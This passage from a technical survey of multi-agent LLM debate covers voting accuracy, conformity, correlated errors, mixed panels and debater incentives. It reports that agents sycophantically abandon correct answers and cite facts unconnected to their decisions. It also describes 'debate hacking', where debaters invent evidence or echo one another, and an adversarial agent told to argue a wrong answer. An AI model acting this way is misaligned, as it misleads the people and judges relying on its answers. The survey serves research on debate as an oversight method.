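The *oracle gap* is the accuracy lost when at least one agent gives the right answer but the vote does not select it. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten agents ended with the right answer on 53.0% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 20.7%, which gives the 32.3-point gap in the table. A perfect method of choosing among the final answers would have closed the gap.

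A small gap isn't necessarily good, because it can also mean that no agent still has the right answer. On MMLU-Hard, Llama's gap was 24.3 points after debate and 41.7 after private revision, even though the vote was slightly more accurate after private revision. At least one agent still had the right answer on 69.3% of questions after debate and 89.3% after private revision.

Guessing also inflates the gap. If ten agents each picked at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, but there would be no way to identify the correct guess by voting. The gap is more meaningful on GSM-Hard, where agents are unlikely to guess the correct number by chance.

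Conformity can make the vote less accurate even when it helps the individual agents. In three of the six pairings of model and test, the average agent was more accurate after debate than after private revision, but the vote was less accurate.

| Test and model | Average agent after debate | Vote after debate | Average agent after private revision | Vote after private revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
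| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 36.9 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 43.8 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 |

Voting works well when agents make different mistakes, because the wrong answers split and the right one gets the most votes. After private revision, the vote scored between five and nine points above the average agent, compared with less than three points after debate. The debating agents had already adopted one another's answers, so there was less independent evidence to count.

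The Round 0 answers saved for the transition table can also help recover correct answers lost in debate. In 100 cases, Ministral's panel solved a GSM-Hard problem by private revision but failed it by debate. At least one agent had been right at Round 0 in 96 of those cases, and a majority in 56. A calculator could have confirmed many of those answers, but only if the operator had saved them.

### Why private revision did worse in another study

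Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got the opposite result. They saved the Round 0 answers of three-agent panels, then continued from them either with the usual debate or with private revision, in which each agent received the debate prompt with only its own previous reply. Private revision ended with fewer correct answers than debate in all eleven comparisons that used models in a reasoning mode, where they write out long chains of thought before answering. In seven of the eleven, the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

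The differences were modest. Qwen3-14B got 13 fewer questions right out of 1,000 by revising privately, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 44 fewer. This 4.4-point difference was the largest in any reasoning-mode run, compared with a 27.6-point deficit for debate with Ministral in *The Cost of Consensus*. Still, the direction was consistent, and a reader of only one of the studies would draw the wrong general rule.

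Panel size explains a good part of the disagreement, because it affects ties. If three agents give three different answers, there is no majority, and Li and colleagues scored such a panel as undecided. Debate tends to move agents toward the same answer, so it settles many of these ties, some of them correctly, while private revision leaves more of them unresolved. Panels of ten seldom tie, and *The Cost of Consensus* broke any ties by adding up the agents' stated confidence.

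Ties at Round 0 can account for much of the gain from debate. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, debate raised the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers from 1,384 to 1,465 out of 2,000. Of that net gain of 81, 35 came from corrections outnumbering collapses, and 46 came from questions on which the panel had been tied at Round 0.

Li and colleagues checked the effect of ties across 12 multiple-choice settings. When ties counted as wrong, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate. When each tie earned the expected credit for guessing at random among the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points worse than debate to 0.4 points better. Private revision also produced fewer collapses into a wrong answer. A tie may be better than a confident guess for an operator who can send undecided questions to a person or a hard oracle.

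Reasoning mode may also matter, but Li and colleagues' result doesn't seem to depend on it. With ties counted as wrong, private revision trailed debate by more in all 12 settings without reasoning mode than in most of the runs with it. *The Cost of Consensus* includes a small test of ten copies of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, on 100 questions from each benchmark. Debate beat private revision on MMLU-Hard, 90.0% to 87.0%, and lost on GSM-Hard, 72.0% to 73.6%. No more than 6.1% of the agents changed their answer in any round. A model that has already worked through a problem at length has less to gain from a second private attempt, and its peers' answers may be more useful to read than four-line ones. That might explain the MMLU-Hard result, though neither study tested it directly.

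More reasoning made debate less likely to overturn a majority, whether that majority was correct or wrong. When Li and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium, the share of correct majorities that collapsed fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, and the share of wrong majorities that the debate corrected fell from 16.0% to 12.2%.

Model strength is a less convincing explanation. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, still did worse on GSM-Hard after debate (58.6%) than after private revision (63.0%). In Li and colleagues' study, the weakest reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was among those that benefited most from having peers.

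Some of the difference may depend on settings that have little to do with debate, such as sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, private revision led debate by six points at a temperature of 0.4. At 0.7, debate led by 1.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone choosing between the two methods should compare them on the panel they intend to use, with the same size, settings and rule for ties.

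### Sycophancy in the transcript

The experiments so far can show that peers changed an agent's answer, but not whether the agent was trying to be agreeable. Yao and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to score each agent in the transcripts from 0, for independent reasoning, to 100, for purely echoing the others. Across their settings on a commonsense test, these scores had a correlation of 0.902 with how often agents abandoned a correct answer during a disagreement.

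That association is very strong, but the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning, so an agent that drops a right answer for its peer's wrong one does badly on both measures almost by definition. The result shows that agents usually showed little reasoning when they abandoned correct answers, but it doesn't establish that a trained tendency to please was the cause. An agent that was confused or following a majority could produce the same transcript.

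Yao and colleagues also manipulated sycophancy, which is better evidence of cause. They wrote eight system prompts and tried them in different combinations. At one extreme was a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, and at the other was a "peacemaker" who puts harmony ahead of accuracy. With two copies of Qwen3-32B on the commonsense test, accuracy ranged from 81.98% when both were peacemakers to 83.87%, compared with 83.62% without any such prompt.

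Making agents more agreeable hurt results by only a point or two, and making them less agreeable gained almost nothing. The effects were larger in some debates between different models, where the best and worst combinations were up to 5.9 points apart. The best combinations often paired a more stubborn agent with a more accommodating one, which makes sense because an agent that never gives way can't be corrected.

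### Stated agreement and actual change on opinion questions

Qian asked whether agents that say they agree have changed their position. Groups of two or three models debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Before each reply, a model received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other's position, or no instruction about tone. With each reply, it recorded how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now chose.

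Tone had a large effect on stated agreement. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10–19% under hostile ones. But Qian found that models' first and last choices were the same in 92.2–96.6% of cases.

In one test, Qian secretly told a model to argue against its partner's central point. The share of the partner's replies that expressed strong agreement fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but the share of partners that changed their chosen option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

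A separate test used neutral filler to control for the effect of added text. Qwen3.8-27B rated its agreement with its own earlier statement from 1 to 7, once after reading its peer's argument and once after reading filler of about the same length. When the model and its peer had been disagreeing, the average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. The content of the argument had weakened the model's support for its earlier wording, although the model usually kept the same option. Another model, Inkling, hardly changed its ratings.

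This seems to conflict with the finding that agents abandon 70% of their correct answers because the studies measured different things. Qian's average includes every model, even those whose partner already shared their view. With no instruction about tone, the models strongly agreed with 65–92% of the messages they received, so many had little reason to change their view. The collapse studies focus on correct answers that an agent or panel could lose, and Yao and colleagues count only debates that began in disagreement.

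When a model in Qian's study conceded, it usually changed its choice too. In 55 of the sampled turns, a model declared strong agreement after its partner pushed back. The model switched options every time in groups built from one model or one model family, and 55% of the time in mixed groups.

A low rate of change can also be enough to cause collapses, even when stability is above 90%. Between 3% and 8% of Qian's comparisons ended in a different option, and many of Li and colleagues' panels lost no more than that share of their correct majorities. The units differ, since the first rate is for individual models and the second is for majorities.

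The kind of question also matters. In arithmetic, a model can find a mistake or persuade another model that it has found one. Opinion questions have no answer key, so neither keeping nor changing a view can be scored as right or wrong. The lesson that carries over from Qian's study is that tone in a transcript doesn't reliably show whether a friendly agent has changed its answer or a hostile one is thinking independently.

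### The same answer for different reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer without agreeing on why it is right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three agents recommend atropine for a patient with a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says that the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. The recommendation is correct, but only the second explanation describes how atropine works.

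Wang and Yang looked for this pattern in two sets of about 500 medical questions each, using three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B and a single round of debate. They split each agent's reasoning into steps and paired every step with the closest one from another agent that had given the same answer. One program flagged contradictions between paired steps, and another scored how similar they were in meaning.

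On the more open-ended set, debate cut the share of contradictory steps from 14.4% to 5.4%, but it also lowered the similarity score from 0.801 to 0.769. The agents contradicted one another less while their reasoning moved further apart, which Wang and Yang call the *consistency illusion*. The effect was negligible on the other set, where every question had four options, and larger with Llama 3.3 70B on a sample of 100 questions.

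The fall in contradictions may not be real. The comparison includes only agents that share an answer, and after the debate no two agents shared one on 14–15% of questions. Before the debate, this figure was 0.4% on the four-option set. That is strange for copies of one model, especially as overall accuracy barely changed, so missing or unreadable answers may account for part of it. When Wang and Yang assumed the worst about the excluded questions, contradictions were more common after debate than among agents that had never talked. Their overall alignment score was still lower after debate, but this adjustment could only have lowered it.

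Their remedy is a stricter format for replies. Each agent must make one specific claim at a time and give grounds for it, such as a medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the debate round, it must also say whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim by another agent, and it must give grounds for any disagreement. An agent may change its answer only if it has seen better grounds or found a factual error in its own reasoning. The format makes the output about 9% longer and needs no extra model calls.

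With these rules, similarity rose during the debate from about 0.84 to 0.91 on both sets. The shared template could explain some of that increase, although the increase shrank by only 6–10% when Wang and Yang removed the field labels before scoring. The score is also a rough measure, since its correlation with three medically trained readers' ratings of 50 pairs of replies was only 0.31.

Under the new format, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with Qwen on both sets and by 6.0 points with Llama, though none of these changes was statistically significant. The format's benefit is that it makes problems easier to see. For each system and set, Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the least aligned reasoning. After ordinary debate, 11 on one set and 15 on the other involved an agent that had adopted the majority's answer with no reasoning, compared with none under the new format. Cases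 in which agents cited conflicting facts for the same answer rose from 2 to 12 on one set and from 1 to 15 on the other, probably because vague prose had hidden them before.

A unanimous answer is easier to audit when agents have to cite a fact, because an operator can look it up. But an agent will cite a fact to meet the requirement, and that fact may have played no part in its decision.

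## Choosing debaters whose errors differ

A vote works best when agents make different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones. The usual advice is therefore to use a *heterogeneous panel*, a group of debaters built on different models. The arithmetic of voting supports this advice, but results from actual debates are more mixed, partly because the added model is often weaker.

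### What shared errors cost

Suppose three agents each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The accuracy of their majority depends on how their errors overlap:

- If the errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is right 78.4% of the time.
- If the agents always err together, they amount to one voter, and the majority is right 70% of the time.
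- If they err together on half the questions and independently on the other half, the result is the average of the two, 74.2%.

Adding agents to the half-shared panel can't raise its accuracy above 85%, because even a very large panel would get almost everything right on the independent half but still only 70% on the shared half. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for models whose errors all depend partly on one common factor. When the errors are perfectly correlated, the panel is no more accurate than one member.

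*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses a formula that turns the overlap into a number of effective votes:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of agents and φ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, with each answer scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right. In the half-shared panel φ is 0.5, so three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent voters, and at that correlation no number of agents would be equivalent to more than two. The formula is more useful for comparing panels than for predicting accuracy. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts 1.5 effective votes into an accuracy of about 70%, but the exact figure for this panel is 74.2%.

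On questions with more than two options, the result also depends on which wrong answers the agents give. Two agents that pick the same wrong option outvote a third that is right, but if they pick different wrong options, the vote is a three-way tie.

### Why similar models settle on the majority's view

These sums describe a vote among agents that haven't talked. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), offer a mathematical account of what happens once they read each other's replies. They assume that a model first infers an underlying idea, or *latent concept*, from what it reads, and then writes its answer from that idea. The weight that an agent gives to an idea θ is proportional to

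P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(reply 1 | θ) × … × P(reply *n* | θ)

Each reply an agent reads multiplies the weight of the ideas that would explain it. In the concert problem, the correct idea is that 48 is 120% of the true attendance, and the wrong idea is to take 20% off 48. Suppose an agent's own reading of the problem favours the correct idea by four to one, and each peer reply that takes 20% off is three times as likely under the wrong idea as under the correct one. After one such reply, the correct idea still leads by four to three. After two, the wrong idea leads by nine to four, and after five it leads by about sixty to one.

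Estornell and Liu prove three results from this. As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the idea they favour approaches zero. As the number of similar replies grows, they outweigh both the dissenting replies and the question. The panel's expected accuracy after the last round falls as more agents share a misconception.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the question and the replies affect an agent's answer only through the idea it settles on, which rules out checking an argument line by line. The formula also counts every reply as separate evidence, even when five copies of a model repeat the same mistake. The first two results hold only in the limit of very many agents or replies, and a panel of three may be far from that limit.

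A debate that never changes the majority answer also preserves correct majorities. The first result therefore predicts few corrections and a lot of wasted computation, but it doesn't explain collapse. The third comes closer to explaining it, since it predicts harm when agents share a misconception. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding other models would prevent shared misconceptions, because models learn from much the same data.

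They propose three changes to what agents see between rounds:

- *Diversity pruning* keeps the replies that differ most from one another, so that many versions of one argument don't crowd out the rest.
- *Quality pruning* keeps the replies closest in meaning to the question.
- *Misconception refutation* has a model list the errors in a reply, refute them and write a corrected version for the others to read.

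Nobody can observe a latent concept, so the pruning steps compare sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. These work badly for arithmetic, where most calculations look alike. A wrong reply can also have an embedding close to the question's. Diversity pruning removes replies from a correct majority as readily as from a wrong one. The proof that it helps covers panels in which at least half the agents share a misconception, and an operator usually can't tell whether they do.

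The experiments, now mainly of historical interest, used GPT-3.5 and small Llama and Mistral models, with six agents and ten rounds. The combined changes raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU from 74% to 79%. Estornell and Liu's twelve comparisons using mixed panels, each with three copies of one model and three of another, are more instructive. With ordinary debate, no mixed panel beat the better of the two corresponding single-model panels, and with the three changes only one did. On arithmetic, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88%, but replacing three of them with Llama-3 lowered the score to 76%.

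### How far the errors of different models overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

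Choosing debaters from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will differ. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

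Chance may be a poor baseline, because some wrong answers are attractive to most models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored the remaining overlap so that 0 means chance and 1 is the maximum. The score averaged 0.141 for pairs whose open-ended writing was most alike in meaning and 0.139 for pairs whose writing was least alike. Differences in what two models wrote were therefore almost no help in predicting whether they would fail together.

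A measure based on file compression did somewhat better. If two models' texts take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share patterns that a comparison of meaning can miss. Average error overlap fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which still shared more errors than chance would produce.

Models' errors can also overlap heavily outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Averaging the three is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts, by the formula above. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

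*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more encouraging estimate. The models in the study had to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. For each pair of models, the paper compares the number of questions both got wrong with the better model's total number of errors. A perfect combination, which is right whenever either model is right, would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task.

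That is a generous upper limit. On a yes-or-no question, one of two disagreeing models must be right, so a perfect combination fails only when both are wrong. Two models guessing independently at random would both be wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a perfect combination would halve the error rate of either one even though neither knows anything. Achieving the gain requires a way to tell which model is right when they disagree, and discussion may not provide one. Chen and colleagues found that when debating pairs sought consensus, which side prevailed had little to do with which was correct.

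### What happens when different models debate

Agents can differ in several ways, and the word "diversity" covers all of them:

- *Model*: the agents run on models with different training.
- *Capability*: some agents are better at the task than others.
- *Information*: the agents hold different evidence.
- *Prompt or persona*: copies of one model have different instructions, such as "meticulous analyst".

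Replacing one copy of a strong model with a different, weaker model can do more harm through lost capability than good through added diversity. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield tested every three-agent mix of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest by a wide margin and Mistral the weakest. The table gives the majority vote's accuracy, in per cent, before and after two rounds of debate.

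| Panel | Commonsense questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
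| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 cases, and in many panels it kept falling from round to round. It fell in five of the six cases where GPT-4o-mini held the majority, but by no more than 2.2 points, which could be noise with 100 questions and five runs. The panel of two Llamas and one Mistral is better evidence that a stronger majority doesn't keep accuracy from falling. Its accuracy fell by 6.8 to 8.2 points, roughly twice the drop for three Llamas debating each other.

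GPT-4o-mini on its own scored 74.8%, 82.6% and 93.2% on the three tests. Only one of the 21 debates beat its solo score on the same test, by 1.4 points. Wynn and her co-authors also found that an agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it, as often happens to a strong model among weaker ones. Promising agents a reward for correct answers did not reliably stop them from abandoning those answers.

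Chen and colleagues saw the same effect with unequal partners. They scored performance from 0 to 100, penalising missed errors more than false alarms, and averaged the scores over ten runs. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone and Llama-3.1-70B scored 77.3, and a consensus-seeking debate between them scored 82.1. When GPT-4o-mini debated Mistral-Small, which scored 62.4 alone, the result was only 76.9, so GPT-4o-mini did better alone. A collaborative protocol, described in the next section, recovered part of the loss. In a smaller test, two copies of GPT-4o-mini did worse than one under every debate method Chen and colleagues tried.

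*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) gives the strongest case for mixing models. Its agents solved puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Each agent first assigned a role to every character. The agents then discussed the characters one at a time and could revise each role before moving on. A vote settled each character's role, with GPT-5 breaking ties.

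Debate raised the share of fully correct solutions from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters and from 3% to 36% on puzzles with eight. GPT-5's tie-breaking may explain some of this gain, but the individual agents also improved, from 35% to 77% on the four-character puzzles. Wu and colleagues had no control in which agents revised their answers privately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading peers' responses and how much from working through the puzzle again one character at a time.

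The debaters' reasoning strength mattered most. A panel's initial accuracy was the best predictor of its final accuracy, and three copies of a strong model beat three copies of a weak one at every difficulty level. Three different strong models did slightly better than three copies of one strong model. After adjusting for the other factors, agents ended with about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles correct on puzzles where they began without a clear majority. An extra pass through the debate made no clear difference.

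Agents in a wrong majority rarely ended the round with the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 34.4% of the time, and the smaller Flash-Lite as little as 3.6% of the time. Agents in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. In a regression, escaping a wrong majority added more to a puzzle's final score than any other change of position, and the effect was larger on harder puzzles. This is partly to be expected, since a vote can't fix an error that most of the panel shares.

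These results seem to differ because the mixture that worked for Wu et al. consisted of three strong models, whereas Wynn et al. added a model that scored 34% on MMLU. Mixing models with different training seems to help when they are about equally capable.

Mixing different models may help a vote as much as it helps a debate. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 panels of three different models and compared each panel's debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same models. Debate scored 88.4%, while the vote scored 89.4% and used less compute. In a related test, mixed panels overturned 63.7% of their wrong initial majorities, against 42.9% for homogeneous panels, so different models did correct each other more often. Across panels, those with more capable members were more accurate, regardless of how varied the members were.

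Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, report a much larger benefit. Replacing one of three Llama-3.1-70B agents with gpt-oss-120b on hard mathematics problems cut the share of first-round answer changes that ended in a wrong answer from 89% to 35%. The share fell because changes to a correct answer rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of all opportunities, while changes to a wrong answer rose only from 11.0% to 14.8%. Because gpt-oss-120b was also better at mathematics, the comparison can't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a better one. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to argue for a wrong answer, the other agents' final accuracy fell to 22%, compared with 42% for the original panel.

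Some weak models complement each other, but an operator can't tell from the models' names which pairs will. In *The Cost of Consensus*, five Llama and five Ministral agents reached 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate, while ten Llamas reached 39.3% and ten Ministrals 20.7%. A panel of Qwen and Llama on the same test scored 33.7%, 25 points below Qwen alone. Overall, mixed teams did worse than the better homogeneous team in six of eight comparisons. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that most mixed panels of small models scored between the best and worst homogeneous ones.

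### Personas and private evidence

Personas are the easiest way to make agents look different, but they lower accuracy in small models. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and gave three of them at a time to copies of one model. Compared with a debate without personas, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on word problems and 7.3 on commonsense questions. Very different personas lowered accuracy less, but they produced no more disagreement in the initial answers than similar ones did. Giving the agents different sampling temperatures also made no measurable difference.

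Giving the agents different evidence is more promising, because their messages can then contain something new. Two copies of one model with different documents may have more to discuss than two different models with the same document. But agents can still fail to use what they are told, as in the Hidden Profile result, so this kind of panel also needs testing.

### Testing a panel before use

An operator can measure error overlap without running any debates. This requires a few hundred questions with known answers, drawn from the kind of work the panel will do.

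1. **Collect independent answers.** Ask each candidate model every question at least twice, with the intended settings, and save the answers. Drop any model that is much weaker than the best one unless it knows something the others don't.
2. **Cross-tabulate each pair.** In an invented example with 200 four-option questions, model A gets 150 right and model B gets 140:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
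| A right | 120 | 30 |
| A wrong | 20 | 30 |

3. **Measure the overlap.** Independent errors would coincide on about 15 questions (25% × 30% × 200), but these coincide on 30, which gives an error correlation of 0.38. Three models with that correlation between every pair would be worth about 1.7 effective votes. Also count how often the two give the same wrong answer. If they do so on 21 of the 30 questions, that is 70%, against 33% by chance.
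4. **Compare a model with itself.** Work out the same figures for two sets of answers from model A. If A and B overlap as much as A does with itself, B adds little variety.
5. **Find the upper limit.** B is right on 20 of A's 50 errors, so a perfect combination would remove 40% of them. If this figure is small, no debate between the two can gain much. If it is large, the gain still depends on being able to recognise the right answer.
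6. **Test the vote.** Compare the panel's majority with a vote over the same number of answers from the best model. Look at the individual questions on which swapping in a new member changes the result, because an average correlation can hide whether it helps where the vote is close.
7. **Test the debate on new questions.** Run the chosen panel on questions that played no part in choosing it, fill in the transition table, and make the usual equal-cost comparisons, using the panel's own independent answers for the vote.

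Some overlap in step 3 will come from questions that are hard for every model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) separates this from other shared error by grouping questions by difficulty and simulating a vote. In the simulation, each model errs independently at its usual rate for each group. If the real vote is about as accurate as the simulated one, the models' shared errors come mainly from question difficulty. Swapping one model for another of similar ability is then unlikely to help much, and a stronger model or a hard oracle may be a better use of the money.

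## Setting the debaters' incentives and guarding against collusion

Two models that make different mistakes can help each other only if they state their disagreements. Whether they do depends partly on their goals. An operator can tell debaters to win, to agree, or to inform whoever makes the decision. Chen and colleagues compare these goals and use the term *debate hacking* for a common failure, in which debaters meet the stated goal with messages that don't help find the truth. A debater trying to win may invent evidence, and two debaters trying to agree may repeat each other.

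### How a message moves an ideal judge

In Chen and colleagues' model, Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes and Bob argues that it is no. The judge has read their initial answers and reasoning. It adds up the evidence as a *log-likelihood ratio*, which is positive when yes is more probable and negative when no is:

Λ = Λ₀ + ℓ<sub>A</sub> + ℓ<sub>B</sub>

- Λ₀ is the judge's starting point, the logarithm of the odds of yes against no after reading the initial answers.
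- ℓ<sub>A</sub> is the weight of Alice's message. To get it, divide the probability of that message if the answer is yes by its probability if the answer is no, then take the logarithm. ℓ<sub>B</sub> is the same for Bob's message.

A message that is equally likely either way has a weight of zero.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a chatbot's reply contains an error. The reply has no errors, but the judge starts out 60% sure that it has one, so the odds of an error are 3 to 2. Bob then points to a line in the user's instructions, and this evidence is three times as likely if the reply is free of errors as it is if the reply contains one. Dividing the odds by three gives 1 to 2, so the judge is now only 33% sure of an error and correctly says no. In natural log odds, the calculation is 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.69.

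The formula treats the two messages as independent pieces of evidence. But in a real debate Bob's reply depends on what Alice has said, and a point that both messages make shouldn't count twice. The ideal judge also knows how likely each message is under each answer, which no real judge does. The model helps explain what debate can add, but nobody could use it to calculate a verdict.

### Winning, agreeing and informing

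| Goal | What each debater tries to increase | Result for an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| Win | The chance that the judge picks its side | In the worst case, the debate adds nothing |
| Agree | The chance that both debaters give the same answer | The judge loses any evidence that the debaters dropped in order to agree |
| Inform | The information its message adds about the right answer | The debate does no harm and may help |

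If debaters are rewarded only for winning, Alice gains from a yes verdict whether or not yes is true. She can give the same confident speech in both cases, and Bob can do the same. A judge who knows this learns nothing from the speeches and may as well ignore them, and then neither debater can gain by saying something else. This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. Game theorists call this kind a babbling equilibrium. The judge in the example would stay at 60% and wrongly say yes.

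Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst equilibrium for the judge, competitive debate leaves the error rate unchanged. Debate can't raise an ideal judge's error rate, because the judge can always ignore the transcript, but it isn't guaranteed to lower it, because the debaters may make arguments that carry no information.

This worst case doesn't rule out competitive debates that inform the judge. Chen and colleagues cite examples, including Anthropic's experiment with judges who had not read the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports such a benefit. The proof shows that wanting to win doesn't guarantee these results, so something else has to make honest arguments more effective than dishonest ones.

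The babbling argument assumes that either debater can say anything, true or false, without penalty. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the debaters also compete, and their expected payoffs add up to one. But the verifier can check a disputed step, so the debater arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff.

Without such a check, the debaters have no reason to prefer an informative equilibrium. Kovařík and Carey (2019) note in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same expected reward. Each debater can therefore do as well when the judge learns nothing as when the judge learns a lot. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets a suitably strict standard, under which a protocol succeeds only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all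 questions.

Debaters who want to agree lose information in a different way. In Chen and colleagues' model, only points that both debaters accept survive. If Bob drops his evidence to reach consensus, the judge stays at 60% and says yes, although given the full evidence, yes is wrong two times out of three. Dropping a point does no harm if it would not have changed the verdict. Evidence only 1.2 times as likely under no as under yes would have moved the judge from 60% to 56%, and the verdict would still have been yes.

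Chen and colleagues prove that when debaters try to inform, an ideal judge does at least as well as it would without a debate. They also claim that any informative message lowers the error rate, which is too strong. A message that moves the judge's confidence from 60% to 56% is informative, but the error rate falls only if some possible message would change the verdict.

The paper ranks informing ahead of agreeing and agreeing ahead of winning. That order comes partly from the definitions, because the error rate for winning uses the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, while the rates for agreeing and informing use the best one. A fair theoretical comparison would use the same rule for all three, so the experiments are better evidence about which goal to give the debaters.

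### Results on error detection

Chen and colleagues tested the three goals on their task of finding errors in GPT-4's responses. The competitive and collaborative debates had a judge that ran on the same model as the first debater. The table uses the same ten-run average scores as before.

| Debaters | Better debater alone | Win | Agree | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
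| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Debating to win did much worse than debating to agree or to inform. Debating to inform beat debating to agree in every pairing, by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and chance would not easily explain these differences. It also beat the better debater in three of the four pairings.

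The scoring rule needs a closer look, though. It is the F2 score, which counts a missed error four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F2 = 5 × errors caught / (5 × errors caught + 4 × errors missed + false alarms)

About 62% of the responses contained an error. A program that labelled every response as wrong would therefore score about 89, higher than any score in the table.

Counting the verdicts gives a clearer picture. One of the three tasks was to check GPT-4's judgements about whether factual questions were answerable. It had 140 responses, 87 of them with errors. Working back from the published scores for a single run gives these counts for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, with GPT-4o-mini as judge:

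| | Errors caught (of 87) | False alarms (of 53) | Right verdicts (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 68 | 39 | 82 |
| Llama alone | 62 | 33 | 82 |
| Win | 32 | 12 | 73 |
| Agree | 74 | 39 | 88 |
| Inform | 78 | 42 | 89 |
| Calling every response wrong | 87 | 53 | 87 |

The competitive debate made the judge far less likely to report an error. False alarms fell, but the judge missed 55 errors and was right only about half the time. The other two goals produced almost the same number of correct verdicts, and neither did much better than labeling everything as wrong.

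Debaters that try to inform don't always beat a strong single model either. When GPT-4o-mini debated the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about errors in maths problems, R1 alone would have given 112 right verdicts out of 140. The pair got 107 right when trying to agree, 105 when trying to inform and 79 when trying to win.

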